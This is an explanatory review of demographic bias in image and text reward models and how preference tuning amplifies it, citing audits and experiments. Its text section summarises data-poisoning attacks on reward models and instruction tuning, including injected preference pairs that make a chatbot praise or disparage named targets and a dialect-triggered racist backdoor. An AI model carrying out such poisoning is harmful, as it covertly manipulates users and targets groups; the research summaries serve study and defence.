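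All four models scored the same images, but only HPSv2.0 strongly favoured those of men. FLUX may generate slightly better images of men than of women, which would lead even a reward model that measured only quality to favour men. But quality could explain the difference between the models only if HPSv2.0 detected flaws that the other three did not.

Cai and colleagues conclude that each reward model's bias matches its training data. That holds for HPSv2.0, but PickScore's average barely differs from CLIP's, and the data behind HPSv2.1 are not public. PickScore's average also hides opposite biases, since the model favours women among Latino people and men among Indian people.

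Prompts about jobs reveal a different pattern. Abdel Magid and colleagues scored three collections of counterfactual sets: CausalFace, which consists of faces, and SocialCounterfactuals and PAIRS, which show people at work and in other settings. For each reward model, collection and prompt, they fitted the regression

score = β₀ + β₁ · race + β₂ · gender + β₃ · (race × gender)

Suppose a reward model's average scores for one prompt are 0.2 for White men, 0.0 for White women, −0.1 for Black men and −0.6 for Black women. With White men as the baseline, β₁ is −0.3, the difference between Black and White men, and β₂ is −0.2, the difference between White women and White men. Adding both effects to the baseline would give Black women a score of −0.3. Their actual score is 0.3 lower, so the interaction β₃ is −0.3.

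The team flagged coefficients with p-values below 0.05. With hundreds of coefficients, some would pass that test by chance, so a pattern across many prompts is stronger evidence than any single result. On average across the five reward models, 27.4 of the 30 prompts with the largest gender gaps named an occupation. The effect was strongest for the plain faces in CausalFace and weaker in SocialCounterfactuals, perhaps because a uniform or a workplace gives the model cues other than gender. Outside occupations, some of the largest gaps came from words that evoke threat or submissiveness, such as "thug", "seductive" and "meek".

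The models tended to score men higher for occupations that mostly men hold in the US, and women higher for those that mostly women hold. But they also scored men higher in a substantial number of mostly female occupations, while they didn't score women higher in mostly male ones.

A reward that follows employment statistics would exaggerate them in a generator that already follows them, even though a developer might defend the reward as realistic. If a generator draws women for 90% of nurses, a reward gap of 1 in women's favour raises that share to 96% when β = 1.

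### Two audits that disagree about race

To compare races, Abdel Magid and colleagues ranked the images in each counterfactual set by score, then averaged the ranks over genders and sets. Images of White people ranked first and images of Asian people last under both HPS and ImageReward.

HPS and ImageReward still favored White people even for unflattering prompts such as "a photo of a dishonest person", so they seem to give White faces a bonus regardless of the prompt. If the two models had merely learned to associate White people with good qualities, they should have ranked White people lower for these prompts. VQAScore, which uses a vision-language model to check whether the image matches the text, did show that pattern, ranking White people above Black people for flattering prompts and below them for unflattering ones.

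Image quality could also produce such a bonus. The counterfactual sets are not perfectly matched and may differ in earrings, facial hair or background as well as race. If the generators drew White faces more cleanly, a reward model that scored only image quality would rank those faces first for every prompt. The consistent results across collections make this less likely, though different generators may share this weakness.

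Cai and colleagues found the opposite for HPSv2.0. They scored FLUX images of each ethnic group under prompts that said only "a person", averaged the scores for each action, and converted the averages into shares with the softmax function:

share of group i = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(s₇))

Here sᵢ is the average score of group i, and seven groups with equal averages would each get 14.3%. HPSv2.0 gave White people the lowest share, 10.1%, and Middle Eastern people the highest, 17.4%. That gap corresponds to about 0.55 standard deviations in the scores, nearly as much as the same model's gender gap. The published figure for White people, −0.04, looks negligible, but it is the difference from 14.3%, not from the highest group.

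| | Abdel Magid and colleagues | Cai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Test images | counterfactual sets | separate FLUX scenes |
| Scoring prompts | a trait or an occupation | an action in a setting |
| Version of HPS | not stated | 2.0 and 2.1 |
| Gender | averaged out | left to FLUX |
| Measure | average rank | average score, converted to a share |
| White people's place | first | seventh of seven (2.0), sixth of seven (2.1) |

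The version of HPS matters a lot for gender but probably doesn't explain the disagreement about race, since White people did badly under both versions Cai and colleagues tested.

The mix of genders could explain part of it. The prompts FLUX received for this test, such as "a White person is baking", didn't specify a gender. If FLUX drew men in all the images of Middle Eastern people and in half of those of White people, HPSv2.0's preference for men would by itself create a gap of 0.30 between the two groups. Gender can't be the full explanation either, because HPSv2.1 slightly favours women and still ranked White people sixth. Naming an ethnicity may also change the clothes or the kitchen that FLUX draws, and those details may affect the reward models' scores.

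Average ranks and average scores can favor different groups, even on the same images. Suppose images of White people score 0.1 higher in eight comparisons and 1.0 lower in two. They have the better average rank, but their average score is 0.12 lower. A developer who picks the best of several images mostly needs the ranks, while one who tunes a generator also needs the size of the gaps.

The counterfactual sets are better for isolating race because they hold more of the image constant and balance gender. Abdel Magid and colleagues also found that generators steered by HPS drifted towards White faces. Still, the result for HPS shouldn't count as settled until someone scores both image collections with the same version of HPS and the same measure.

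### Labels or encoder?

A reward model's bias may come from its preference data or from the encoder it was built on. HPSv2 and PickScore were both fine-tuned from CLIP, so CLIP's scores for the same images show how biased they were before preference training. Any change must have come from that training, though not necessarily from the labels, because the choice of prompts and image pairs can also affect bias.

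By this test, HPSv2.0's lean towards men came from preference training. HPSv2.0 and HPSv2.1 both started from the same CLIP encoder, which leaned very slightly towards women, and HPSv2.1 ended up close to that starting point. But annotators needn't have preferred men, because honest judgements of quality could produce the same lean if the better generators in HPDv2 drew more men.

The case for blaming the labels is stronger for attractiveness, because the face-ranking study found the bias in people. PickScore's scores differ from CLIP's in the direction of that bias. When Mannering and colleagues added lipstick to a face, CLIP's score tended to fall (a correlation of −0.31) and PickScore's tended to rise (0.51).

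Occupational bias more likely comes from the encoder or the web data it was trained on than from preference data. Abdel Magid and colleagues report that the bias matches employment figures for reward models in general, and the five models they tested include CLIP and VQAScore, which were not trained on preference pairs. Relabelling a preference dataset would probably leave much of this bias in place.

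In both audits, CLIP leaned towards White people. It gave them the largest share in the FLUX test, at 16.1%, and generally ranked Black people last in the counterfactual sets. Preference training strengthened this lean in one audit and reversed it in the other.

CLIP can't serve as a control for ImageReward or HPSv3, which are built on other encoders. None of the three audits reports scores for those encoders before preference training, so ImageReward's preference for White faces could come from its annotators, its image pairs or its encoder.

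The only direct test of the labels is Cai and colleagues' experiment with the man-preferred and woman-preferred reward models, whose gender scores were +1.53 and −0.74. The labels moved the scores 1.14 either side of their average, +0.39, which is 0.46 above CLIP's starting point. Labels can therefore decide which gender a reward model favours, but something else in the training pushed both models towards men. Both may have learned to reward lighting or style that FLUX's pictures of men happened to have. With only one training run for each set of labels, the shift could also be chance.

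## How does a biased reward change the pictures and videos produced?

A biased reward can change a generator's output far more than the gap in its scores suggests, because tuning multiplies the odds of whatever scores higher. In one experiment, adjusting pictures to raise their HPS score turned most of the non-White people in them White. In another, tuning a video generator with HPSv2.1 cut the share of men in its videos from 90% to 61%. Tuning can therefore reduce a bias as well as deepen it, and a reward model's average scores poorly predict which will happen.

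### From a reward gap to a share of the output

In the ideal case described earlier, tuning weights each output's starting probability by e^(score/β). Suppose a share p of the outputs for some prompt have an attribute before tuning, and that these outputs all score r + g while the rest score r. After tuning, the odds of the attribute are

p · e^((r + g)/β) / ((1 − p) · e^(r/β)) = p/(1 − p) · e^(g/β)

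The shared score r cancels, and tuning multiplies an attribute's original odds by e^(g/β), where g is the reward gap. In the car example, the gap is 2.94, and e^2.94 is about 19. If an attribute appears in 2% of outputs before tuning and β = 1, its odds of 2 to 98 become 38 to 98, which is a 28% share. Halving β squares the multiplier to 361 and raises the final share to 88%. With β = 0.1, even a gap of 0.3 multiplies the odds by 20.

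Multiplying the odds by the same 19 would lift an attribute from 90% to 99.4%, a rise of only nine points. Odds are therefore better than percentage points for comparing generators with different starting shares. BadReward's largest effect, from 2.34% to 87.5%, multiplies the odds by about 290.

Real scores also vary among outputs that share an attribute. The multiplier is then the average of e^(r/β) over outputs with the attribute, divided by the same average over the rest, so the highest scores count the most. If both sets of scores follow bell curves with standard deviations s₁ and s₀, the multiplier is

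exp( g/β + (s₁² − s₀²)/(2β²) )

Even if both groups had the same average score, standard deviations of 1 and 0.8 with β = 0.5 would double the odds of the group with more varied scores appearing. An audit that compares only average scores would miss this.

### Picking the best of several pictures

A developer can also leave the generator alone, produce n pictures for each prompt and keep the one with the highest score. If the reward model always scores pictures with the attribute higher, the chosen picture lacks it only when all n candidates do, so the attribute appears with probability

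1 − (1 − p)^n

If the reward always ranks pictures with a certain attribute above those without it, an attribute present in half the samples appears in 94% of the pictures chosen as the best of four. An attribute present in 2% of samples rises to 8% when the best of four is chosen and 28% when the best of sixteen is chosen. Tuning with a reward gap of 2.94 and β = 1 also raises it to about 28%.

If two pictures are otherwise equal, a score gap of 0.01 has the same effect as a gap of 10. Usually they aren't equal, and differences in quality will often outweigh the bias. For example, HPSv2.0 scores a random picture of a man above a random picture of a woman about 67% of the time. If a generator draws men and women equally often, a quarter of all pairs show two men and half show one of each, so choosing the higher-scoring picture from each pair yields a man in 25% + 50% × 67%, or about 59%,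 of cases.

### Where the formula stops being a good guide

The formula describes the end of ideal training, which developers rarely reach. They stop early. Online training can also reinforce only what the generator samples, which is why BadReward's "anime cat" attack failed. Some methods have no β. In the video experiment described below, for example, the reward is one part of a larger training objective.

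The reward gap also differs from prompt to prompt. Suppose a generator draws men and women equally often for each job, and the reward gap is 2 in favour of men for pilots and 2 in favour of women for nurses. With β = 1, tuning raises the share of men to 88% for pilots and lowers it to 12% for nurses. If users ask for both jobs equally often, men still appear in half of all the pictures. A developer who checked only the overall share would find no change, although both stereotypes had become much stronger.

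### Pictures that turn White

A one-step image generator turns a grid of random numbers, called the starting noise, into a picture in a single pass. Abdel Magid and colleagues used a method called ReNO, which adjusts this noise and leaves the generator unchanged. ReNO scores the picture, calculates how a small change to each number would affect the score, adjusts the numbers to raise the score, and repeats this 100 times. A second term in the objective keeps the noise close to the kind of noise the generator was trained on.

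They wanted to know whether this would change the race or gender of people in pictures whose prompts named only an occupation, such as "photo of a doctor working in a hospital". Because generators seldom draw some groups for such prompts, the team first had to search for noise that produced, say, an Asian woman. They then ran ReNO on three generators with several rewards. One reward was a control that depends only on how much fine detail a picture contains and was not trained on any data.

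The results below come from heatmaps published by Abdel Magid and colleagues. The last column is estimated from the group sizes. White people made up 62% of the 1,800 starting pictures.

| Reward | Non-White pictures that became White | White pictures that became non-White | White share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 89.2% | 0.9% | 95% |
| ImageReward | 76.1% | 3.3% | 90% |
| CLIP | 36.2% | 13.4% | 67% |
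| PickScore | 21.0% | 21.6% | 54% |
| LAION-Aesthetics | 19.9% | 36.4% | 44% |
| Control | 19.6% | 9.7% | 61% |

The first column averages the figures for Asian, Black and Latino people. About a fifth of non-White pictures became White even under the control, so disturbing the noise causes some of the change by itself. Subtracting the control's share leaves roughly 70 percentage points attributable to HPS, 57 to ImageReward and 17 to CLIP. Under PickScore, about as many non-White pictures became White as under the control, but more White pictures changed, mostly to Black.

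As a second check, the team minimised the HPS score instead of maximising it. Only about 25% of the pictures of non-White people then changed to show White people, and 16% of the pictures of White people changed to show Black people. The changes in race therefore depend on whether the score is maximised or minimised, which fits the finding from the counterfactual sets that HPS and ImageReward rank White people first.

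Pictures of women also turned into pictures of men more often than the reverse, especially under ImageReward (39% against 10%) and CLIP (26% against 13%). Under PickScore the two rates were almost equal. In the published list of settings, the phrases for eight of the 15 occupations contain "his" or "her". If those words stayed in the prompts during optimisation, they probably made changes of gender less frequent.

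The size of these effects is less certain than their direction. Abdel Magid and colleagues tested only one optimisation method, which raises each picture's reward over many steps, much as a very small β would. A developer who optimises less strongly could see much smaller changes. The starting pictures were also unusual because they came from noise found by a search. Such noise may be unstable, so that any strong push returns the picture to the generator's default, and the control may have pushed less strongly than HPS did.

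The team labelled each picture by comparing its CLIP features with average features from the Chicago Face Database, a set of portraits of people who reported their own race and gender. No person checked the labels. If a reward changed the lighting or style, the classifier could record a change of race where a person would not. The team had tried classifying skin tone instead, but found that too sensitive to lighting. Their search targeted four groups, but the classifier labelled 1,114 of the resulting pictures White and only 78 Latino, so either the search or the classifier worked poorly for some groups.

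### More skin, younger faces and ignored prompts

A reward can also change how people look without changing who they are. To test this, Abdel Magid and colleagues used prompts that named a gender, such as "full body photo of a female eating a pizza". An image classifier rated each picture as neutral or as one of three levels of sexual content, and the team counted everything above neutral as sexualised.

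Optimising for PickScore raised the rate of sexualised pictures by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. The largest increase for any combination of generator and reward model was 25 points, with PixArt-α and PickScore. The count includes even the lowest level of sexual content, so these figures don't measure nudity alone.

Such a classifier may flag women more readily than men in similar clothes, so the team also measured how much of each visible person was bare skin, excluding the face. PickScore increased this share 2.3 times as much for women as for men, so the classifier's bias probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The result is also consistent with the sexualised images in PickScore's training data.

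The preference for attractive faces also shows up in the generated images. Mannering and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion v1.5 with HPSv2.1, and a smaller generator of celebrity faces with PickScore. They measured attractiveness from 0 to 1 with a network trained on people's ratings of real photographs. Over three rounds of training, the faces from both generators scored higher on average, and their scores varied less. Some of the drop in variation may only be due to scores bunching near the top of the scale.

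The celebrity-face generator also began to produce younger and more feminine faces, and it often changed non-White faces into White ones. In the ReNO results for PickScore, however, the White share fell. The two sets of results came from different generators and prompts, so PickScore's effect on race probably depends on the generator and prompts used.

Users may not be able to avoid the effect by asking for the opposite. Mannering and colleagues ran ReNO with HPSv2.1 on 5,000 pictures per generator, using the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face". PixArt-α followed the prompt at first, with an average attractiveness of 0.15. After 20 steps the average was 0.87, and the HPSv2.1 score had risen from 0.284 to 0.348. With SDXL-Turbo, average attractiveness rose from 0.49 to 0.69.

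HPSv2.1 is supposed to reward pictures that match their prompts, but here the score rose as the match got worse. This can happen whenever an attractive face adds more to the score than matching the prompt does. The highest-scoring picture then doesn't match the prompt, and harder optimisation makes the mismatch worse. The attractiveness network agreed with human labels on only 81% of test photographs, but a jump from 0.15 to 0.87 is too large to be explained by its errors.

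In a smaller run with 300 pictures, 61 faces changed from male to female and three from female to male. Nearly all the faces that changed age group became younger. A classifier labelled every face White before and after, so this run gives no information about race.

Mannering and colleagues also checked how common preference tuning was among the 18 open-weight image generators on Arena's leaderboard in August 2026. Ten had been tuned this way, three had not, and the documentation for the other five was unclear. Those ten don't necessarily share the biases described here, because many developers use their own preference data.

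### One video generator, three reward models

Cai and colleagues compared three reward models more directly by using each to tune the same video generator, the distilled version of VideoCrafter2 that they also tuned with their purpose-built gendered reward models. The training adjusted the generator to raise the reward model's scores for individual video frames. They then made ten videos for each of 294 prompts that named an action and an ethnic group but no gender.

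| Reward model used for tuning | Its gender score on FLUX images | Video gender score | Men in the videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | +0.80 | 90% |
| HPSv2.0 | +0.60 | +0.91 | 96% |
| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | +0.23 | 61% |
| PickScore | −0.12 | +0.37 | 69% |

All three changes in the videos were statistically significant. The generator already showed mostly men, and HPSv2.0 increased their share. The other two reward models brought the videos much closer to an even split between men and women, although men were still the majority.

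Tuning shifted the share of men in the direction each reward model's average scores favored, but the size of the shift didn't match the size of the preference. Tuning with HPSv2.0, which had a large preference for men, multiplied the odds of showing a man by 2.4, while tuning with HPSv2.1, which had a tiny preference for women, divided them by 5.8. The three models use different score scales, which could explain some of this mismatch but not the results within ethnic groups. PickScore scored Indian men above Indian women, yet tuning with it cut the share of men in videos of Indian people from 93% to 63%. Its preference for women was strongest among Latino people, but videos of them changed least, and 86% still showed men.

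The preference for attractive faces may explain part of this. PickScore and HPSv2.1 both reward attractiveness strongly, and the ReNO test with HPSv2.1 shows that pushing faces toward attractiveness can make them more feminine. If the same happened in the videos, the share of women would rise even where the reward model doesn't score women higher on average. Nobody has tested this, and each reward model had only one tuning run.

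Results from two finished video generators add to the doubt. InstructVideo, which was tuned from ModelScope using HPSv2.0, had a gender score of 0.53 against ModelScope's 0.48, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.11). T2V-Turbo, which was tuned from VideoCrafter2 using HPSv2.1 and two models that match videos to text, scored 0.83 against VideoCrafter2's 0.76 (p = 0.009). So a generator tuned partly with HPSv2.1 became more male-dominated, the opposite of what happened with HPSv2.1 alone. But VideoCrafter2 had already reached 0.80 after distillation, before any preference tuning, so distillation may have caused much of the rise.

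For ethnicity, Cai and colleagues define a group's score as its share of the videos minus one seventh, the share it would have if all seven groups appeared equally often. Their tables can't follow that definition, because some scores are as low as −0.43 and no share can be below zero. The numbers do fit if the baseline is one divided by the number of groups that appeared at all. They then convert to whole numbers out of 420 videos, ten for each of 42 prompts that said only "a person":

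| Reward model used for tuning | Published score for White people | Videos showing White people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64 | 374 (89%) |
| HPSv2.0 | 0.37 | 364 (87%) |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.43 | 390 (93%) |
| PickScore | 0.68 | 371 (88%) |

White people's dominance therefore barely changed. The published score fell sharply under HPSv2.0 mainly because only two groups, White and Middle Eastern, remained in the videos, which raised the baseline from a quarter to a half. On the same reading, the two untuned generators mentioned earlier showed White people in about 89% and 97% of videos, rather than the 83% and 91% that the stated definition implies. The team's measure of overall diversity did not change significantly under any of the three reward models.

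Three people labeled 400 videos to check the vision-language models' labels. They agreed with one another more on gender (a kappa of 0.92, where 1 is perfect) than on ethnicity (0.82), and the models' labels also matched theirs more closely on gender.

### Steadier portrayals

The person in a generated video can seem to change from one frame to the next. To measure this, Cai and colleagues calculated what share of each video's 16 classified frames matched the label for the whole video. Tuning increased the number of videos in which all 16 frames matched:

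| Reward model used for tuning | Gender the same in every frame | Ethnicity the same in every frame |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.5% | 56.7% |
| HPSv2.0 | 98.3% | 70.5% |
| HPSv2.1 | 94.4% | 83.3% |
| PickScore | 94.1% | 75.6% |

Cai and colleagues argue that this makes bias harder to spot. A viewer can see that something is wrong when a face flickers between identities, but a smooth video of another male doctor looks natural. They describe tuning as a possible "bias stabilizer".

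The measurements support the claim about steadiness better than the claim about bias. Steady portrayal also makes a video better, and a video counts as steady whether the person shown remains a man or a woman throughout. Under HPSv2.1 and PickScore, gender became steadier even as the videos became more balanced. Some of the increase in steadiness may also come from clearer faces, which are easier for the classifiers to label consistently. The experiment had no viewers, so it did not test whether people are more likely to accept a stereotype when the video is smooth.

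## What happens with reward models for text?

An attacker can steer a text reward model by adding false preference pairs that make up a few percent of its training data, and ordinary training can give it biases that nobody planned. In one test on legal questions, putting "I am a woman" in front of the worse of two answers cut a reward model's accuracy by 18 percentage points. AI judges have also passed on a hidden preference for an animal by choosing between lists of numbers. Those experiments didn't test whether a demographic bias can spread the same way.

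### Making a chatbot praise a brand

In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) provided early evidence that injected pairs can control what a language model says about a named company or group. They tried to make a model mention each of six targets, including Coca-Cola, Pfizer and refugees, either favourably or unfavourably. They poisoned two datasets for each combination of target and sentiment, making 24 attacks in total. None used a trigger, so an attack succeeded fully only if the model brought up the target whatever the user asked.

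The team had another language model rewrite good answers so that they mentioned the target in the desired tone. They then injected three kinds of pairs:

- the desired mention, chosen over an answer that people had rejected
- the desired mention, chosen over a mention in the opposite tone
- the answer people had rejected, chosen over a mention in the opposite tone

The last two kinds teach the reward model to respond to the tone as well as the name. The team added 3,500 pairs to Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), which takes its answers from Reddit and its labels from upvotes, for a poison ratio of about 1%. They added 2,000 to part of HH-RLHF, for a ratio of 4.6%. The table shows how often the reward model scored the planted answer above the original answer that people had chosen:

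| Dataset and tone | Clean reward model | Poisoned reward model |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, favourable | 30.5% | 95.2% |
| HH-RLHF, unfavourable | 13.9% | 80.4% |
| SHP, favourable | 62.1% | 91.2% |
| SHP, unfavourable | 67.4% | 88.5% |

The HH-RLHF results are more striking because the clean reward model usually ranked the planted answer lower. On SHP, the clean model already ranked the planted answer higher about two times in three, perhaps because a language model writes more polished answers than Reddit users do. Accuracy on ordinary pairs changed by at most 0.2 points in either dataset, so a developer who checked only this accuracy would have seen nothing wrong.

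The generator then wrote 32 answers to each prompt, trained on the one with the highest score, and repeated this twice more. Baumgärtner and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the desired mentions became more common each round and reached at least 10% of the top-ranked answers. Of the 24 attacks, 18 succeeded. In ten of the 12 favourable attacks, at least 95% of the top-ranked answers praised the target. Unfavourable mentions were harder to produce, and in five of those attacks they ended up in 3% or less of the top-ranked answers. The BenchDoor attack described earlier was also meant to plant a negative opinion, which may be one reason it had so little effect on one of its models.

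These results also depend on the generator. The team put the planted answers into its supervised fine-tuning data too, so it had started to mention the target before the reward model scored anything. A reward model can only pick from what the generator writes, which is also why BadReward's "anime cat" attack failed. Every attack succeeded when the fine-tuned generator mentioned the target in the desired tone more than 5.3% of the time. At that rate, about 82% of groups of 32 answers contain at least one such mention. Poisoning the reward model still mattered, because a clean one choosing among the poisoned generator's answers picked few mentions of the target until most of the answers contained one.

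Users would soon notice a chatbot that praised Coca-Cola in 95% of its answers, so a real attacker would probably want a much weaker effect. The experiments also used only one generator, an 11-billion-parameter version of FLAN-T5, which is far less capable than current chatbots. *Best-of-Venom* shows that a small share of poisoned pairs can create a preference for a named target and that repeated selection can amplify it, but it is weaker evidence about how much poisoned data an attacker would need today.

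### A dialect as the trigger

A trigger can be a dialect rather than a particular word. In *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025) wrote prompts in African American Language (also called African American Vernacular English), paired them with toxic answers based on ten racist stereotypes, and mixed them into ordinary training examples. They poisoned instruction tuning, a supervised stage in which a model learns from prompts with a single answer each. The attack involved no preference pairs or reward model.

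They then gave the tuned models prompts in African American Language and in standard American English, and had a classifier score the answers for toxicity. The results for two sizes of Llama 3.2 were as follows:

| Clean examples | Poisoned examples | 1B, African American Language | 1B, standard English | 3B, African American Language | 3B, standard English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 4,000 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 5.3 | 0.8 |
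| about 4,000 | 4 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| about 4,000 | 40 | 8.0 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| about 4,000 | 200 | 23.8 | 11.5 | 35.1 | 4.5 |
| 15,000 | 50 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 16.6 | 0.4 |
| 15,000 | 100 | 4.4 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 15,000 | 200 | 66.1 | 7.4 | 2.4 | 1.8 |

Toxicity was higher for African American Language in every row, and much higher in some. The scores were otherwise erratic. The 3B model's score fell from 16.6 to 1.5 when the number of poisoned examples rose from 50 to 100. With 200 poisoned examples among 15,000 clean ones, the smaller model scored 66.1 and the larger one 2.4, although Abbas and colleagues conclude that larger models are more vulnerable. The paper reports one score per condition without error bars, so chance may explain much of this variation.

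An attacker could try the same thing with preference pairs, and a dialect would suit this attack as a trigger. A search for rare phrases would miss it because it is spread over many words. It is also uncommon in preference datasets, so few clean pairs would contradict the poisoned ones. Unlike a secret phrase, a dialect trigger would affect people who were writing the way they normally do.

### "I am a woman"

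Reward models can also respond to identity when nobody has tampered with the data. Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, put short sentences such as "I am a woman" or "I am black" at the start of answers and left the rest unchanged. They used two measures:

winrate deviation = share of answers for which the version with prefix 1 beats the version with prefix 2, minus 0.5

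accuracy deviation = accuracy with prefix 1 on the better answer and prefix 2 on the worse one, minus accuracy without prefixes

Here the "better" answer is the one people preferred. The first measure compares two copies of the same answer, so an unbiased reward model should score about zero on it. The second tests whether the prefixes can change the ranking of two different answers.

The team's main example was a reward model built on Llama 2 7B and trained on SHP's legal-advice questions. It preferred "I am a woman" to "I am a man" with a winrate deviation of 0.40, which means that the woman's version won about 90% of the time. It preferred "I am a woman" to no prefix in almost 99% of cases. Without prefixes, the model agreed with the human label on 79% of pairs. Prefixes changed that as follows:

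| On the better answer | On the worse answer | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| "I am a woman" | nothing | +9.0 |
| "I am a woman" | "I am a man" | +5.8 |
| "I am a woman" | "I am a woman" | −0.1 |
| "I am a man" | "I am a woman" | −9.2 |
| nothing | "I am a woman" | −18.0 |

The two measures can differ widely. If a prefix added 0.01 to every answer's score, the winrate deviation would be 0.5, the highest possible, but the prefix would almost never change which of two different answers scored higher. Accuracy falls only when the bonus is larger than the reward gap between the answers. If the bonus for "I am a woman" is about the same for every answer, the last row means that the better answer's lead was smaller than this bonus in 18% of pairs. The bonus would then overturn nearly a quarter of the model's correct rankings.

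Race prefixes had similar effects. Answers with "I am black" scored higher than those with "I am white" in 79% of comparisons, and adding "I am black" to only the worse answer cut accuracy by 15 points. For a model trained on SHP's questions about human resources, adding "I am a man" to the better answer and "I am a woman" to the worse one lowered accuracy to 47%, slightly worse than guessing.

The test is artificial, since a chatbot rarely starts an answer by stating its race or gender. Kumar and colleagues present the prefixes as a diagnostic tool, and the results don't show that the reward model would favour users who are women. Reddit commenters who mention personal circumstances may write in a warmer or more convincing way, and the model may have learned to reward that kind of opening. This would explain why answers with almost any prefix scored higher than answers with none, but not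 why "woman" scored higher than "man" so often.

### Did the bias come from the data?

The same prefixes had different effects after training on different datasets. Across the reward models that Kumar and colleagues compared, the usual order of preference was:

| | Trained on SHP (Reddit) | Trained on HH-RLHF (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | woman, man, no prefix | no prefix, then woman level with or above man |
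| Race | black, Hispanic, white, no prefix | no prefix about level with white, then Hispanic, then black |

The order of the races reversed, and "no prefix" moved from last place to first. The order of the genders did not reverse, since "woman" did at least as well as "man" in both datasets. People wrote the answers in SHP and language models wrote those in HH-RLHF, so a statement of identity may have looked more out of place in HH-RLHF. The results for race in HH-RLHF were also noisier.

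Comparing the reward models with the language models they were built from gives stronger evidence that the bias comes from the data. Before preference training, the language models had different biases. For example, Flan-T5-Large favoured "white" over "Hispanic", while Falcon-7B did the opposite. After training on SHP, they all favoured "woman" and "black", so the same preference data led to the same bias despite different starting points. Adding randomly prefixed copies of the training pairs reduced the effect.

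A more recent audit, *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026), complicates this explanation. It tested 27 models, of which 16 were dedicated reward models and the rest were mostly generators tuned with DPO. In one test, the two sentences in each pair differed only in a pronoun. Five leading reward models showed no shared gender preference. Skywork-8B chose the male version in 73% of pairs, Eurus-RM-7B chose the female version in 65%, and ArmoRM-8B was almost exactly balanced. Ghazaryan and Dönmez suggest that gender preference depends largely on the individual training run and isn't a systematic property of preference data.

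The two findings are compatible because the five models had only partly overlapping training data and differed in their base models and training methods, while Kumar and colleagues held the data constant. Separating the effect of the training run from that of the data would require training several reward models on the same data with different random seeds.

The dedicated reward models did mostly agree on stereotypes about gender and occupation. Given a short context and two ways to continue it, 12 of the 16 significantly preferred the continuation with a gender stereotype, and none significantly preferred the opposite. The counts were the same for occupational stereotypes, but for race, seven models preferred the stereotype and seven avoided it. ArmoRM-8B, which was balanced in the pronoun test, chose the gender stereotype in 67% of pairs, the highest rate among the five leading models,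 so a developer who ran only the pronoun test would have missed this bias.

Combining different kinds of stereotype into one score can also hide a bias. Skywork-8B's overall stereotype score was close to zero because the model scored stereotypes about gender and occupation above the alternatives, but scored those about race and religion below them. The results also depend on how the test is worded. Adding an explicit request for a completion to the prompt lowered Skywork-8B's share of male choices in the pronoun test from 73% to 61%.

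Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, likewise found that reward models can systematically reward harmful stereotypes. The models also matched the opinions of several demographic groups poorly, and prompting them to take a group's perspective was not enough to fix this.

### From the reward model to the answer

A bias in a reward model's scores affects users only if it carries through tuning. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) traced such a bias through tuning in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they mentioned a woman or a man, or a Black or a white person, and kept the pairs where this difference shouldn't affect the answer. A current reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, scored identical answers higher when the prompt mentioned a white person or a man.

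That alone would be harmless, because tuning with GRPO depends only on the reward gaps between answers to the same prompt. Harm arises when the prompt changes which answer scores higher. Suppose a reward model scores a direct list of steps higher when the patient is a man, and a warm, reassuring answer higher when the patient is a woman. Tuning will then train the generator to answer the two patients differently, even if the average scores are equal. Demir and colleagues found signs of this, since the bonus for white and male prompts was larger for answers that the generator had written for those prompts.

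They then used this reward model to tune a small language model, Qwen3-4B. Its answers became more helpful, but the differences between groups grew. In a test of yes-or-no decisions about people, its gap between groups was larger than that of any model the team had tuned to reduce such gaps. Three AI judges also rated it worst at keeping its advice, tone and assumptions about people's abilities the same across groups.

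Ordinary tuning may have a weaker effect, because every training prompt in this experiment mentioned race or gender. The starting model was also unusually neutral, since the team had first fine-tuned it on examples that didn't mention people. Still, the experiment links a bias in a current reward model to worse treatment in the generated text, a link the prefix tests did not cover.

### Answers in African American Language

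The way people write can reveal who they are, even when they don't say it. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 preference pairs from RewardBench, a standard test set. They translated the prompts and answers from standard American English, which they call White Mainstream English, into African American Language, using fixed grammar and spelling rules that speakers of the dialect had checked. If the rules preserve the meaning, the better answer in each pair should still be better after translation.

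All 17 reward models became less accurate on the translated pairs. Average accuracy fell 4 points, from about 78% to 74%, which means nearly a fifth more mistakes. The drop was statistically significant for 12 models, and the largest was 7 points. Some of the added mistakes concern safety. Given a request in standard English for a partner's iPhone PIN, one model correctly scored the refusal higher. When the request left out "is", as speakers of the dialect often do, the same model gave the higher score to the answer that revealed the PIN.

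The team also compared the two versions of each answer directly. All 17 models scored the standard English version higher, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. Even when the prompt was in African American Language, they scored it higher by 0.34 to 0.85, so they don't only reward answers that match the user's dialect. A generator tuned with these models would learn to answer in standard English whatever dialect the user writes in.

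Results were much less consistent for texts written by people. Mire and colleagues scored 2,365 posts and transcripts in African American Language against standard English versions written by people. Six models scored standard English higher, nine scored African American Language higher, and two showed no significant difference. These texts had no prompts and were mostly social media posts, so they differ from what reward models usually score.

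The rule-based translations can also sound unnatural. Speakers who rated the spelling rules on social media texts gave the results 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for sounding natural. A reward model might give an awkward translation a lower score whatever its dialect, which could explain part of the preference for standard English. The drop in accuracy is better evidence of harm, because the order of two answers shouldn't change if both sound equally awkward. But awkward text may be harder to judge in general, so the study doesn't show how much of the drop comes from the dialect.

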